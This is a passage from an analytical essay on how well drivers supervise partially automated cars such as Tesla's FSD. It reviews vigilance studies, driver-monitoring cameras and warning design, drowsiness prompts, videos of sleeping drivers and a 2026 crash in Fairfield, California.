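| Deliberate neglect | No time at all | Eyes on a phone | A penalty she expects to face |

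The causes of inattention overlap in practice. Both trust in the car and boredom can lead a driver to spend more time on her phone. Researchers who count only missed hazards can't tell which cause was responsible, so it helps if they also record where drivers looked or ask them what they knew.

### Missed hazards within 40 minutes

In 1948, the psychologist Mackworth measured the vigilance decrement by having British radar operators watch a doctored clock for two hours and report when its hand moved wrongly. Their accuracy fell sharply after half an hour, and more recent versions of the experiment have found similar declines after 15 minutes, according to Scientific American.

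*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) reports a study in which participants watched for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. They caught fewer hazards and responded more slowly as the drive went on, and they rated the task as demanding and stressful.

The same researchers ran a second experiment with 60 drivers, mostly students aged about 20, who handed over their phones and watches beforehand. The simulated car followed a straight rural road in fog at 60 mph, passing another car waiting at a junction every two or four seconds. About 1 in 19 of these cars stuck out 38 centimetres into the driver's lane. The automation supposedly couldn't detect the cars that stuck out, and participants had to press a button on the steering wheel when they saw one.

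In Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), drivers caught at best about 88% of the dangerous cars, even in the first ten minutes. Their accuracy dropped by 7% to 21% over the drive. They did better in the first ten minutes than in any later period, and the later periods didn't differ significantly from one another.

Drivers also pressed the button less often for harmless cars over time, so they had become more reluctant to respond at all. Dangerous cars made up 10% of the waiting cars in the practice drive but 5% in the main drive, so some of this reluctance may have been a gradual adjustment to the lower rate. But that adjustment can't explain why drivers also became worse at telling dangerous cars from harmless ones.

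The experiment tested whether supervisors miss hazards because watching exhausts them or because it bores them. Drivers caught fewer hazards when cars came every two seconds, and when they couldn't predict which side of the road the next car would be on. If boredom were the cause, having more cars to inspect should have helped. The researchers concluded that supervising overloads people.

However, even the easier version had 15 cars a minute, so the experiment compared a busy task with a busier one. The overload theory also predicts a steeper decline over time in the harder versions, but the difference wasn't significant. McWilliams and Ward (2021) argue in *Underload on the Road* that partly automated highway driving asks so little of drivers that their attention lapses. Both theories could be right, but about different roads. A driver worn out by city traffic needs a rest, while one on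 an empty motorway may need something useful to do.

The detection rates probably don't carry over to real driving. Each waiting car was in view for only a third of a second, so a driver could miss it while checking a mirror, whereas most real hazards stay in view for longer. But a dangerous car appeared every 38 or 75 seconds on average, whereas a self-driving car that makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles would make one every 17 hours at the same speed, and its driver would have no similar task to keep her in practice between errors.

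Driving by hand is tiring too, so a decline in performance under automation counts against automation only if it is steeper than the decline in manual driving. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) compared the two in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*. People driving by hand performed about as well at the end as at the start, but those supervising the automation got worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones and raised more false alarms. False alarms had fallen in the 60-driver experiment, so the reduced ability to tell the cars apart is the more consistent finding.

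There is also some evidence from real roads. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan, with and without automation, while responding to a simple signal. Their performance declined more over time with automation on. The measure is indirect, because someone can be slow to answer a signal while watching the traffic closely, but the result suggests that the decline is not just a product of simulators and fog.

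### Drivers who know the rules and look away

A driver might also stop watching because she is confused about what the car is doing, for example if she thinks it is in a Level 3 mode. In *Mode Errors and Intentional Violations in Visual Monitoring of Level 2*, Boos, Feldhütter and colleagues (2020) tried to separate this mistake from deliberate neglect by tracking the eyes of 30 people during a 60-minute simulator drive and interviewing them afterwards.

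Participants monitored the system much less during Level 2 driving, and less still the longer the system worked reliably. Interviews showed that more than half had known the system was at Level 2 and needed monitoring but had neglected to monitor it, so clearer labels on the screen would not have helped them.

The growing neglect also looks like over-reliance, since people watched less as they saw the system work reliably. An interview can show that a driver knew the rule, but not whether she broke it because she trusted the car or because she was bored. People in a simulator know that nothing can hit them, so they risk less by not watching than they would on a motorway.

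Google saw similar behaviour on real roads. In 2012 it lent cars that could drive themselves on the freeway to employees from outside its self-driving team. The employees promised in writing to pay attention at all times and knew that cameras were filming them. In a 2015 report on the project, Google described one who turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. John Krafcik, then head of Google's sister company Waymo, said in 2017 that the cameras had also recorded people putting on make-up and napping.

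Google concluded that people trust a technology very quickly once they see it work. It dropped the highway product and concentrated on cars that need no supervisor. But Google described incidents without giving rates, so we don't know what share of the employees behaved like this. Because these drivers could have died, the trial still makes one excuse for the Munich results less convincing.

A survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, found that regular users of Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Autopilot often treated their cars as fully self-driving, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Reports Many People Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving* (2022). They were also more likely to eat or text while driving. Respondents probably underreported texting because it is illegal in most states. Police and other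 motorists have also found drivers asleep.

### The first weeks and months

*Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) followed 30 people who had never used Level 2 automation. Each commuted around Salt Lake City in a borrowed Tesla, Volvo, Nissan or Cadillac for six to eight weeks, while cameras filmed the driver and the road. They could use automation on the interstate as often as they liked, except on one randomly chosen day each week, when they had to drive by hand.

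On the days when people could choose whether to use automation, they yawned and nodded more with it on than when driving by hand. Without the control days, this would have looked like evidence that automation makes drivers tired. But they showed no significant difference in fatigue between using automation and driving by hand on a control day. They probably switched automation on for the dull parts of the commute, which would have made them drowsy anyway. They sensibly used it less in heavy traffic and bad weather.

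Distraction didn't rise much either, as the only side task that increased with automation was listening to the radio. This seems to conflict with the naturalistic studies of glances, in which drivers looked away more with automation on. But Cooper and colleagues counted tasks such as texting and calling, and a driver can look at the dashboard or out of the side window without doing any of them. The commutes could also be as short as 20 minutes, which left less time for attention to fade.

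Among drivers who received warnings from the car, the warnings did become more frequent over the weeks, and Cooper and colleagues took this as a sign that the drivers were relaxing. But the Teslas, Volvos and Nissans issued these warnings when the driver put too little force on the wheel. Only the Cadillac tracked the driver's eyes, and only one of the 30 people drove it. The drivers had become more casual about holding the wheel, but they may have been watching the road as carefully as before.

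Dunn and colleagues had earlier proposed that drivers go through phases, cautious at first while they learn what the system does and later willing to divert their attention. Cooper's data support this only partly. Warnings rose, but drivers used automation about as much in the last weeks as in the first, and they fidgeted more over time whether it was on or off. Eight weeks may also be too short to test this. Only 12 of the 30 drivers were still in the data by week eight, mainly because loan lengths varied.

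Interviews cover longer periods but rely on memory. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and the beta version of FSD for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*. Drivers described becoming complacent with Autopilot over time. Some let their minds wander or slept, and some hung weights on the steering wheel so that the car would register hands on it. Over-reliance alone can't explain the weights, because using them takes planning.

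The same people found FSD Beta stressful, because they had to be ready for it to do something unsafe at any moment. Their personalities can't fully explain why they reported complacency with one system and strain with the other. A more obvious explanation is that FSD Beta made mistakes far more often. If that is the reason, drivers may have supervised it well partly because of those mistakes, and they may not pay as much attention to today's version.

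Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that serious Autopilot accidents almost always involved experienced users, and that the problem was "more one of complacency, like we get too used to it". Experienced users also drive most of the miles, so they would have most of the accidents even if experience made no difference.

### Drivers who stayed alert

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, Fridman and colleagues (2019) examined 18,928 occasions on which Autopilot was switched off and identified 8,729 "tricky situations" among them. They judged that the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time in every one of these situations.

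Slashdot's *MIT Study* gives a slightly different total of 8,682 situations. Drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of them and responded promptly in 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% fell under "other", and no situation involved a slow response or a missed detection.

The researchers started from disengagements, so a miss could enter their sample only if somebody or something switched Autopilot off afterwards, as in a crash, and there were no crashes in the data. If the car drifted towards the next lane while the driver was reading a text, and then drifted back, Autopilot stayed on and the episode was left out. Zero misses out of 8,729 would imply a true miss rate below about 1 in 2,900 if the researchers could have spotted every miss, but they couldn't. The study is good evidence that drivers who take over usually do so in time, but it provides little evidence of how often drivers failed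 to take over when they should have.

Edward Niedermeyer, who discloses that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter, raised other objections in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats*. Some participants drove cars owned by MIT, after background checks and more training than a buyer gets. Others drove their own Teslas, and MIT had recruited them partly through online forums, where many members are fans of the company or hold its shares. Fans and shareholders have a motive to behave well on camera. But Google's employees became inattentive even though they were also on camera, so filming alone doesn't keep people attentive.

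Fridman and colleagues suggested that Autopilot's imperfections may have kept drivers alert. The drivers covered 323,384 miles, about 112,500 of them on Autopilot, and met roughly one tricky situation for every 13 miles on Autopilot. A driver who meets a problem several times a week is unlikely to forget that the car needs watching.

Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2021) also reported some encouraging results in *Bears in our midst*. They strapped an oversized pink teddy bear in a high-visibility jacket to the back of a car. While each participant drove for an hour on an interstate in Maryland, that car overtook them three times and stayed in view for about 30 seconds each time. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything odd about the vehicles ahead.

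*Drivers New to Automated Assists More Often Missed a Giant Teddy Bear* (Schrader, 2021) describes a study of whether 31 drivers remembered a giant teddy bear that had passed them. Eight didn't recall the bear, sixteen recalled it but not how many times it had passed, and seven got both right. Nearly all of those who regularly used Level 2 automation noticed it with the system on. Among newcomers with the system on, more than twice as many missed the bear as in either of the other groups.

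Mueller and colleagues suggest that automation can free a driver's attention once the driver is used to it. The comparison among newcomers supports the idea that automation takes up attention at first, although each group had only ten people. The claim about experienced users is weaker because none of them drove with the system off. They may have been more observant people who would have spotted the bear without it.

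Eye-tracking showed that, while the bear was in view, drivers who later failed to recall it looked straight ahead 76% of the time, compared with 70% for those who got everything right. The successful drivers looked more to the sides and the edges of the road (13% of the time, against 6%). A driver can therefore follow the instruction to face forwards for most of an hour and still not take in an object as large as the giant bear.

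Mica Endsley, who developed much of the theory of situation awareness, drove a Tesla Model S for six months. She had more attention to spare and felt more aware of the road, but she also called the system an "enabler" of poor behaviour. Her experience fits the mixed evidence, though she was only one driver and was unusually self-aware.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from who took part and what they were free to do. Greenlee's students had no phones, so they had little chance to neglect the task, and their decline was mostly vigilance decrement. Google's employees had phones and laptops with them on their commutes. Tesla enthusiasts on a forum who chose to join a study probably know the system's weak points better than the average buyer.

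The studies also measured different things. Greenlee's team counted hazards that drivers failed to report, the Munich researchers measured how much people watched, and Fridman and colleagues judged the timing of takeovers. A driver can do badly on the first two and well on the third. The later study by Morando's team found that drivers looked away more with Autopilot on, and Electrek reports that it used data from the same MIT project. This is consistent with well-timed takeovers if those drivers looked away on easy stretches and looked up again before difficult ones.

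Cabrall (2016) reviewed the research and found little overlap between the classic vigilance decrement and the tasks used in driving experiments. Simulator and road studies also differed considerably in their instructions and conditions. Applying results from one kind of study to another therefore needs justification, and laboratory vigilance tests such as Mackworth's clock are a limited guide to attention on a real drive.

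The frequency of errors seems to me the most important difference, but it is also the one that researchers have tested least.

Drivers in Greenlee's study faced a hazard about every minute, and those in Fridman's faced a tricky situation about every dozen miles. No study here followed people whose car made a dangerous error only once in several months, which is the situation better software creates.

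### Fewer errors, less attention

In the earlier invented example, the car made one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the driver missed 1% of them, so one went uncaught every 100,000 miles. Now suppose new software cuts errors to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses 10%. One error still goes uncaught every 100,000 miles, so the better software hasn't made the trip any safer.

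If errors become k times rarer and the driver misses r times as large a share of them, the rate of uncaught errors is multiplied by r/k. Supervised driving becomes safer only if r is smaller than k. The table shows three drivers who start out equally attentive and become less so at different rates as the software improves.

| The car errs once every | Driver relaxes slowly | Driver relaxes in step | Driver relaxes quickly |
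|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | Misses 1%: one uncaught per 100,000 miles | Misses 1%: one per 100,000 | Misses 1%: one per 100,000 |
| 10,000 miles | Misses 3%: one per 333,000 | Misses 10%: one per 100,000 | Misses 30%: one per 33,000 |
| 100,000 miles | Misses 10%: one per 1,000,000 | Misses 100%: one per 100,000 | Misses 100%: one per 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 miles | Misses 30%: one per 3,300,000 | Misses 100%: one per 1,000,000 | Misses 100%: one per 1,000,000 |

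For the driver who relaxes quickly, the first improvement triples the number of uncaught errors, because she pays less attention while the car still makes errors she has to catch. The second improvement only brings the number back to where it started. After that her attention can't fall any further, so every further improvement makes her safer.

The miss rate could rise even if she watched as carefully as ever. Engineers tend to fix the common, predictable errors first, such as braking too late for a familiar type of junction. The errors that remain may be sudden, strange and harder for anyone to catch.

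A driver won't learn much about how good the car is from her own experience. Suppose she drives 12,000 miles a year with the system on. If it errs once every 1,000 miles, she sees about one error a month. If it errs once every 10,000 miles, she has a 30% chance of seeing none all year, and if it errs once every 100,000 miles, the chance is 89%. A year without an error is only about three times as likely with the much better car, but she will probably treat it as stronger evidence than that.

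### What researchers would have to measure

To find out which column real drivers are in, researchers need both the system's error rate and its drivers' miss rate over time. They can't get either from counting takeovers, because many takeovers are unnecessary and drivers who miss a harmless error don't take over.

Measuring how often drivers miss the car's errors would require people who don't know what the driver did to review samples of ordinary driving, including stretches with no takeover, and mark the errors. It would also require simulating what the car would have done without each takeover. The miss rate is the number of uncaught errors divided by the total number of errors.

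If one error goes uncaught every 100,000 miles, researchers would need about five million miles with each software version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version had halved the rate. Over that distance, they would expect about 50 uncaught errors with the old version and 25 with the new one.

Researchers also have to separate the effects of experience from those of software updates, because a driver who has owned her car for a year has both more experience and better software than when she started. They could compare new and long-standing users on the same version, but the long-standing group will be missing people who disliked the system and stopped using it. Following the same drivers through an update avoids that problem, provided the researchers record what the drivers did in the weeks before it.

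The timing of the misses would help to identify their cause. If they cluster late in long trips, among drivers who are looking at the road, the vigilance decrement is the likely cause and breaks should help. If they increase with months of ownership and drivers are still looking at the road, over-reliance is more likely. If most of them happen while the driver is holding a phone, the car needs a better way to get drivers to put their phones down.

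## Checking the driver with cameras, steering sensors and warnings

Google's employees didn't keep watching the road, even though they had promised in writing to pay attention. Cars with Level 2 systems therefore monitor the driver with cameras, steering sensors and warnings to check that someone is supervising. This monitoring can catch a driver who is reading her phone, but it is much less useful when she is looking at the road and has stopped thinking about it.

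### From the first reminder to a suspension

Tesla relies mainly on a cabin camera near the rear-view mirror, which the driver can't switch off. According to Tesla's Model Y manual for versions before 15, the camera checks whether she is looking at the road and whether she is holding a phone or other device. When the camera has no clear view of her hands and arms, the car periodically prompts her to turn the wheel slightly, and a sensor measures the force.

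A driver who stops paying attention goes through these stages:

1. She repeatedly looks away, and the touchscreen shows "Please pay attention to the road". The message disappears once she looks back. A phone in her hand also brings up a reminder.
2. If she ignores the reminders, the car gives a series of stronger warnings, with sounds as well as messages.
3. If she ignores those too, the car makes self-driving unavailable for the rest of the trip. Tesla calls this a "strikeout".
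4. If she still doesn't steer, a chime sounds continuously, the hazard lights come on and the car slows to a complete stop.
5. After five strikeouts, she loses FSD and Autosteer, Tesla's simpler lane-keeping feature, for a week.

The manual gives no times for these stages, so a driver can't tell from it how long she could look away before the first message. It also mentions stopping but not pulling over. A car that stops in a motorway lane at night is safer than one that carries on with nobody watching, but other drivers still have to avoid it.

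The suspension rule is fairly lenient. Each strikeout locks the driver out for the rest of the trip, so reaching five takes at least five trips, and Tesla removes a strikeout after three and a half days without another. A driver who ignored the warnings and got a strikeout every four days would get about 90 a year and never lose access for longer than a trip. But Tesla counts strikeouts per car, so two people who share one can reach five between them.

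Takeovers don't count against the driver. This is a sensible rule, because a driver who feared losing the feature might otherwise hesitate to brake.

### From hands on the wheel to eyes on the road

Electrek reports that Tesla's cars for years checked only for force on the steering wheel, until the company began using the cabin camera as well in 2021. The camera became the main check for FSD in 2024. According to the release notes in Not Tesla App's *FSD (Supervised) v12.4.2*, the camera needed enough light and a clear view of the driver's eyes and arms, without sunglasses; otherwise the car relied primarily on steering force. Version 12.5.4 added support for sunglasses that September, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD attention monitoring system also checks for handheld devices*.

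Tesla took longer to change its instructions about hands. In April 2025, it still told drivers in the Model S manual to keep their hands on the wheel. In the 2026 manuals for newer cars, it asks them to stay attentive and be ready to take over. Tesla still requires owners of a Model S from 2012 to 2020 to hold the wheel, presumably because those cars have no cabin camera.

Tesla's requirements are stricter for European drivers. In the Netherlands, Tesla defines attentiveness as having both eyes on the road and hands available to take over. The driver may let go of the wheel, but her hands must be empty, and a message appears if they aren't. Before using the system, she has to watch a video and pass a short quiz.

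Tesla has also promised fewer prompts. On 8 August 2025, it said an upcoming update would "reduce the need for driver attention", and two days later it said development was trending towards fewer "nags". Both statements appear in a letter to Tesla from Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation. *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has since claimed version 14.3.3 nags drivers less.

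A fall in prompts could be good or bad for safety. If the camera software has become better at recognizing that a driver is watching the road, she gets fewer false alarms and still gets the correct warnings. If Tesla has allowed her to look away for longer, she gets fewer correct warnings too. Counting prompts can't distinguish these explanations, so someone would have to film drivers independently and compare what they were doing with the warnings they received.

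The company's position on phones is also unclear. When asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state, according to Digital Trends. In the July 2026 manual, however, the company tells drivers not to use handheld devices with FSD and says that detecting one triggers a reminder.

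Musk's answer implies that the car can judge when traffic is light enough for the driver to look away. This could work for hazards the car has detected. But if the software has missed a stopped lorry, it will treat the road ahead as clear and let the driver look at the phone for longer, just when the driver most needs to watch the road.

### What a camera can establish

A camera with a good view of the driver's face can detect whether her eyes are open, roughly where she is looking, and whether she has a phone in her hand. This is useful because a driver with closed eyes can't be supervising the car.

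To catch an error, a driver has to look at the right object, recognize it, and realize that the car is about to handle it badly. Even the first is hard to measure. Suppose the camera software can estimate the direction of her gaze to within five degrees either side. At a distance of 50 metres, this covers a strip almost nine metres wide, or more than two motorway lanes. She could be looking at a pedestrian on the kerb, the car in front or an advertisement behind them.

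Better eye-tracking would show more precisely where drivers are looking, but drivers can face the road and miss something obvious, as in the teddy-bear experiment, or watch an obstacle and still hit it, as on the Volvo test track. A gaze monitor would probably have recorded most of these drivers as attentive.

A car could go further and compare the driver's gaze with the objects it has detected. If a cyclist is approaching from the right and she hasn't looked right, the car could warn her. But it can't check whether she has noticed a cyclist it hasn't detected, because the software has no location to compare with her gaze. This kind of monitoring therefore helps least with silent failures of perception.

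A steering sensor measures attention less directly than a camera does. It detects turning force, which a driver can apply while looking at her phone. A driver who holds the wheel still on a straight road may apply none, even if she is paying attention.

### False alarms and misses

A false alarm here means a warning to a driver who is supervising properly, and a miss means no warning to one who isn't.

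| What the driver is doing | What the car measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a side road for a gap in traffic | Face turned away from the road ahead | Possible false alarm |
| Holding the wheel still on a straight road | Too little turning force | False alarm, if the car relies on steering force |
| Watching the road with her arms out of the camera's view | No clear view of her hands | Unnecessary request to turn the wheel |
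| Reading a message with one hand on the wheel | Enough turning force | Miss, if the car relies on steering force |
| Facing the road while planning dinner | Eyes open and forwards | Miss |
| Watching a stopped van and assuming the car will brake | Eyes open and forwards | Miss |
| Nodding off while driving towards a low sun | A poor view of her eyes | Possible miss |

The last row reflects the limits that Tesla gives for a related feature. Tesla's *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning* lists sunrise, sunset, tunnels, glasses, hats, masks and extreme seating positions as things that can affect performance. Monitoring remains active when the driver wears sunglasses, according to the FSD manual, but it may still be less accurate than usual.

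Low sun is a particular problem because it can affect both the camera that watches the driver and the cameras that watch the road. The car may then be more likely to make a mistake just when it is less able to detect that the driver isn't watching. As in the earlier example of fog, multiplying the separate failure rates would underestimate the risk of both failures happening together.

Some owners have also deliberately defeated these checks.

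### How long to let a driver look away

Designers of a gaze monitor must choose how long a driver can look away from the road before getting a warning. A short limit catches more distraction but also interrupts drivers who are checking a mirror.

For a rough idea of the trade-off, suppose an attentive driver makes 180 legitimate looks away per hour, lasting one second on average, while looks at a phone last four seconds on average. If the lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which long looks are progressively rarer, the share of looks that last longer than the limit t is

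exp(−t/m)

where m is the average length. These numbers are invented, and real looks won't follow the formula exactly.

| Limit | False alarms for an attentive driver | Looks at a phone that trigger a warning | Distance covered before the warning, at 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 24 an hour | 61% | 60 metres |
| 3 seconds | 9 an hour | 47% | 90 metres |
| 5 seconds | 1.2 an hour | 29% | 150 metres |
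| 8 seconds | 1 every 17 hours | 14% | 240 metres |

With a two-second limit, the attentive driver would get a false alarm every two and a half minutes and would probably soon be furious. She would hardly ever get one with an eight-second limit, but a distracted driver could then finish most messages without a warning.

A limit on the length of each look away from the road also fails to catch a driver who keeps glancing back and forth. Someone who looks at her phone for 1.5 seconds, at the road for half a second and at her phone again for 1.5 seconds never breaks a two-second limit. One solution is to give her a running allowance of two seconds, which shrinks while she looks away and recovers at the same rate while she looks at the road. She would use it up one second into her second look at the phone. Tesla's manual refers to drivers who "repeatedly" look away, so its software presumably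 takes some account of earlier looks.

The limit can also depend on the road. In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) tested this with 91 students in a desktop simulator. In four of the seven groups, people drove by hand and the car took over when they were distracted, reversing the usual roles. For two of these groups, the car took over once the driver had looked away for three seconds. For the other two, it took over only if it was also about to leave the road or hit something.

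Adding the second condition reduced unnecessary interventions by the car without any measurable loss of safety, and people preferred that version. Cabrall and colleagues suggest that even a correct detection can feel like a false alarm. A driver who knows she looked away on an empty, straight road may still find the warning unjustified and start to ignore later ones.

The researchers' monitor was also much stricter than Tesla's about when a distracted driver counted as attentive again. The driver had to look at the road for four seconds. The researchers had planned on two, but a technical fault changed the setting. Tesla's message disappears once the driver starts paying attention, so a quick look up can easily clear it.

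The experiment is limited because each drive lasted under three minutes, the groups had about 13 people each, and everyone had to do a memory task on a laptop beside the simulator. A version that takes the road into account also depends on the car detecting the danger, so it makes more sense as a backup for a human driver than as a way to decide when the person supervising the car can relax.

### Whether warnings change what drivers do

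Drivers respond to warnings, but they tend to learn exactly what makes them stop. In 2024 IIHS published a study of 14 people who had never used Autopilot and drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. In about half of these, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect.

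Most of the warnings ended within a few seconds, usually because the driver nudged the wheel, and few reached the later stages. By that measure the warnings worked very well. But over the month, drivers became more likely to look away, do something else or take both hands off the wheel around the time of a warning. They had learned how to stop a warning and how long they had before the next one.

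The study had no group without warnings, so it can't show whether these drivers would have been even less attentive without them. With only 14 people, a few individuals could also account for much of the change. The car checked steering force, so nudging the wheel was the response its warnings required. Camera-based warnings to look at the road should at least make drivers look at it more.

The reminders on the Volvo test track seem to have had this effect, though more than a quarter of the drivers in those two experiments still hit the obstacle.

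Evidence is mixed on whether holding the wheel helps. Cabrall and colleagues also had two groups supervise an automated car that drove straight at a fallen tree and then at a stalled motorcycle, without warning. People with a hand on the wheel were better at responding than those with their hands off. On the Volvo track, drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed about as often as those who didn't. When Tesla switched from checking for hands on the wheel to checking for eyes on the road, it gave up a possible advantage in responding for a signal more closely related to attention. A carmaker could require both, as Tesla still does in China.

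A recall in December 2023 shows how hard it is to tell whether better warnings have solved a problem. Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States because Autopilot's controls were not sufficient to prevent misuse. It disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent out software with more prominent alerts and suspensions for inattentive drivers. Four months later, after crashes in cars that already had the new software, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Digital Trends points out that a high completion rate for such a recall does not prove that the update worked, because it only measures how many cars received it.

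### Super Cruise and BlueCruise

GM's Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise both use a camera to check that the driver is watching the road, and neither requires her to nudge the wheel as proof. If she looks away, Super Cruise flashes a light bar and then gives stronger warnings. If she ignores them all, it stops the car and contacts GM's emergency service. BlueCruise displays warnings in the instrument cluster and plays sounds, then slows the car if she ignores them.

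In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems. It rated Super Cruise marginal, and BlueCruise, Autopilot and the beta version of FSD poor. Lexus's Teammate was the only system rated acceptable, and none received the top rating of good.

To do well in the IIHS ratings, a system has to monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, escalate its warnings quickly, and slow the car if she doesn't respond. IIHS also checks things that have little to do with cameras, such as whether the car changes lanes without the driver's agreement and whether the automation works with her seat belt unfastened. BlueCruise's lower overall rating therefore doesn't show that its camera is worse than GM's at detecting distraction.

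These ratings judge the design of the safeguards rather than how drivers respond to them. Even when a system gives every warning on time, drivers can look up, clear the message and go back to their phones. The ratings are also out of date for Tesla, which made the camera its main check for FSD after IIHS published them.

### Suggesting FSD to a drowsy driver

Some Teslas can also detect signs of drowsiness, such as yawns and frequent blinks. When this feature appeared in 2023, it worked only with Autopilot off, above 65 km/h and after at least ten minutes of driving, according to the European manual quoted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Vehicles Will Now Warn Drowsy & Inattentive Drivers* (2023).

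In 2025, Tesla reportedly began using drowsiness and lane-drift warnings to recommend Full Self-Driving (FSD). With software update 2025.32.3, drivers could see the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", and a similar one appeared when the car drifted in its lane. WIRED reported the wording, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, quoted it in a press release republished by Capitol Releases.

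In her letter, Topka asked Tesla to explain the new function. She was concerned that the function would promote FSD to people who were drowsy or otherwise impaired, encourage over-reliance and imply that the car could drive safely without continuous monitoring. She also asked whether Tesla still stood by its manuals, which at the time required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and how it reconciled them with its public statements about drivers needing to pay less attention.

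The best argument for the message is that some tired people will keep driving despite any warning, and they may be safer if the car stays in its lane, brakes for traffic and tracks their eyes. But a drowsy person is badly suited to supervising. She has even less to do than when driving by hand, so she may fall fully asleep, and the offer of help may persuade her to keep driving when she would otherwise have stopped for a rest.

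Which effect is larger depends on what drivers would have done without the message. Suppose 100 drowsy drivers see it and all switch FSD on, which halves their risk compared with driving by hand. Count the risk of one drowsy driver driving by hand as one unit. If 30 of them would otherwise have stopped, the message reduces the total risk from 70 units to 50. If 60 would have stopped, it raises the total from 40 to 50. If drowsy people are no safer with FSD than without it, the message does harm if even one driver keeps going because of it.

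A car could avoid much of this problem by telling the driver to take a break and directing her to the next place to stop. FSD could still help her get there. The message "Stay focused with FSD" instead suggests that the system will cure her drowsiness.

Krishnamoorthi reasonably distinguishes between the two messages. An alert driver who drifts briefly out of her lane may benefit from assistance and can still supervise it. But if the car detects drowsiness, that is evidence that she may not be able to supervise the assistance.

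Tesla says the driver must always supervise. According to Sukheja's *California man crashes into police car after falling asleep*, its website states that current features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". But Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* reports that Tesla has also often posted on social media about drivers feeling more rested with FSD. Both messages can be true on an ordinary trip, but they conflict when the driver is already too tired to supervise.

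### Videos of sleeping drivers

In 2026, NBC News identified 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted that year. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that NBC also found 13 citations issued to drivers in California. One owner who sleeps with FSD on told NBC that "the taboo has fallen away" as the system has improved, which fits the worry that drivers relax as errors become rarer.

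These counts can't show how common sleeping is. Tesla has well over a million active subscriptions, and most drivers who fall asleep aren't filmed by people in other cars. But some of the people in the videos may have been pretending to sleep, or using Autopilot rather than FSD.

A short clip of a sleeping driver does not prove that the monitoring failed. The car gives several warnings before it stops, so a ten-second video could show a driver just before a warning wakes them. A video of someone asleep for several minutes would be much stronger evidence. Sleep is also a fairer test of a camera than most kinds of inattention, because a camera can in principle detect closed eyes. If drivers can sleep for long periods without the car stopping, the system is failing at one of its easier tasks.

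Krishnamoorthi wrote to the US transport secretary, Sean Duffy, on 9 September 2026, requesting answers by the end of the month. He asked whether NHTSA knew of the videos and considered them a systemic problem, and whether it had contacted Tesla. He also requested data on inattention in crashes since the start of 2024 and NHTSA's own assessment of the cabin camera, and asked what findings would lead to a recall. Tesla, NHTSA and Duffy's department did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

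Testing the driver-monitoring camera directly would be most useful. Regulators could record when each warning comes as volunteers on a test track close their eyes for set periods in different light. They could then compare cars without guessing how many people sleep on public roads.

### The Fairfield crash

Late on 13 October 2026, five weeks after the letter, California Highway Patrol (CHP) officers had closed four lanes of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, with flares and cones while they investigated a fatal crash. A Tesla drove into the closure at freeway speed and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The driver, a 22-year-old man from Sacramento, said he had been asleep with FSD on, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*.

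Investigators have not independently confirmed that FSD was on. CHP has not released the car's model or software version, and Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* notes that the agency did not say whether the system had been engaged throughout. A driver who has hit a police car also has a reason to blame their own car. After a similar crash in South Barrington, Illinois, in October 2025, the driver admitted he had fallen asleep, and Jalopnik warned that his claim to have been using Autopilot might be true or just a convenient excuse.

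If the Fairfield driver's account is correct, the car failed to respond to a closed road and the monitoring failed to get him to respond in time. The car's data could help establish whether FSD was on and whether it warned him. If FSD was off, the crash is not evidence about its monitoring. Otherwise, it may have sounded warnings that didn't wake him, or it may have given none, which would suggest that the camera software had classified a sleeping man as attentive.

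How long he had been asleep would also matter. At 105 km/h, a car travels almost 900 metres in 30 seconds. If he had fallen asleep half a minute before the closure, a car whose system took 30 seconds to go from the first warning to braking would have reached the patrol car before it began to slow down. But if he had been asleep for ten minutes, no reasonable warning schedule could explain why the car was still travelling at freeway speed.

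## Learning from crash investigations

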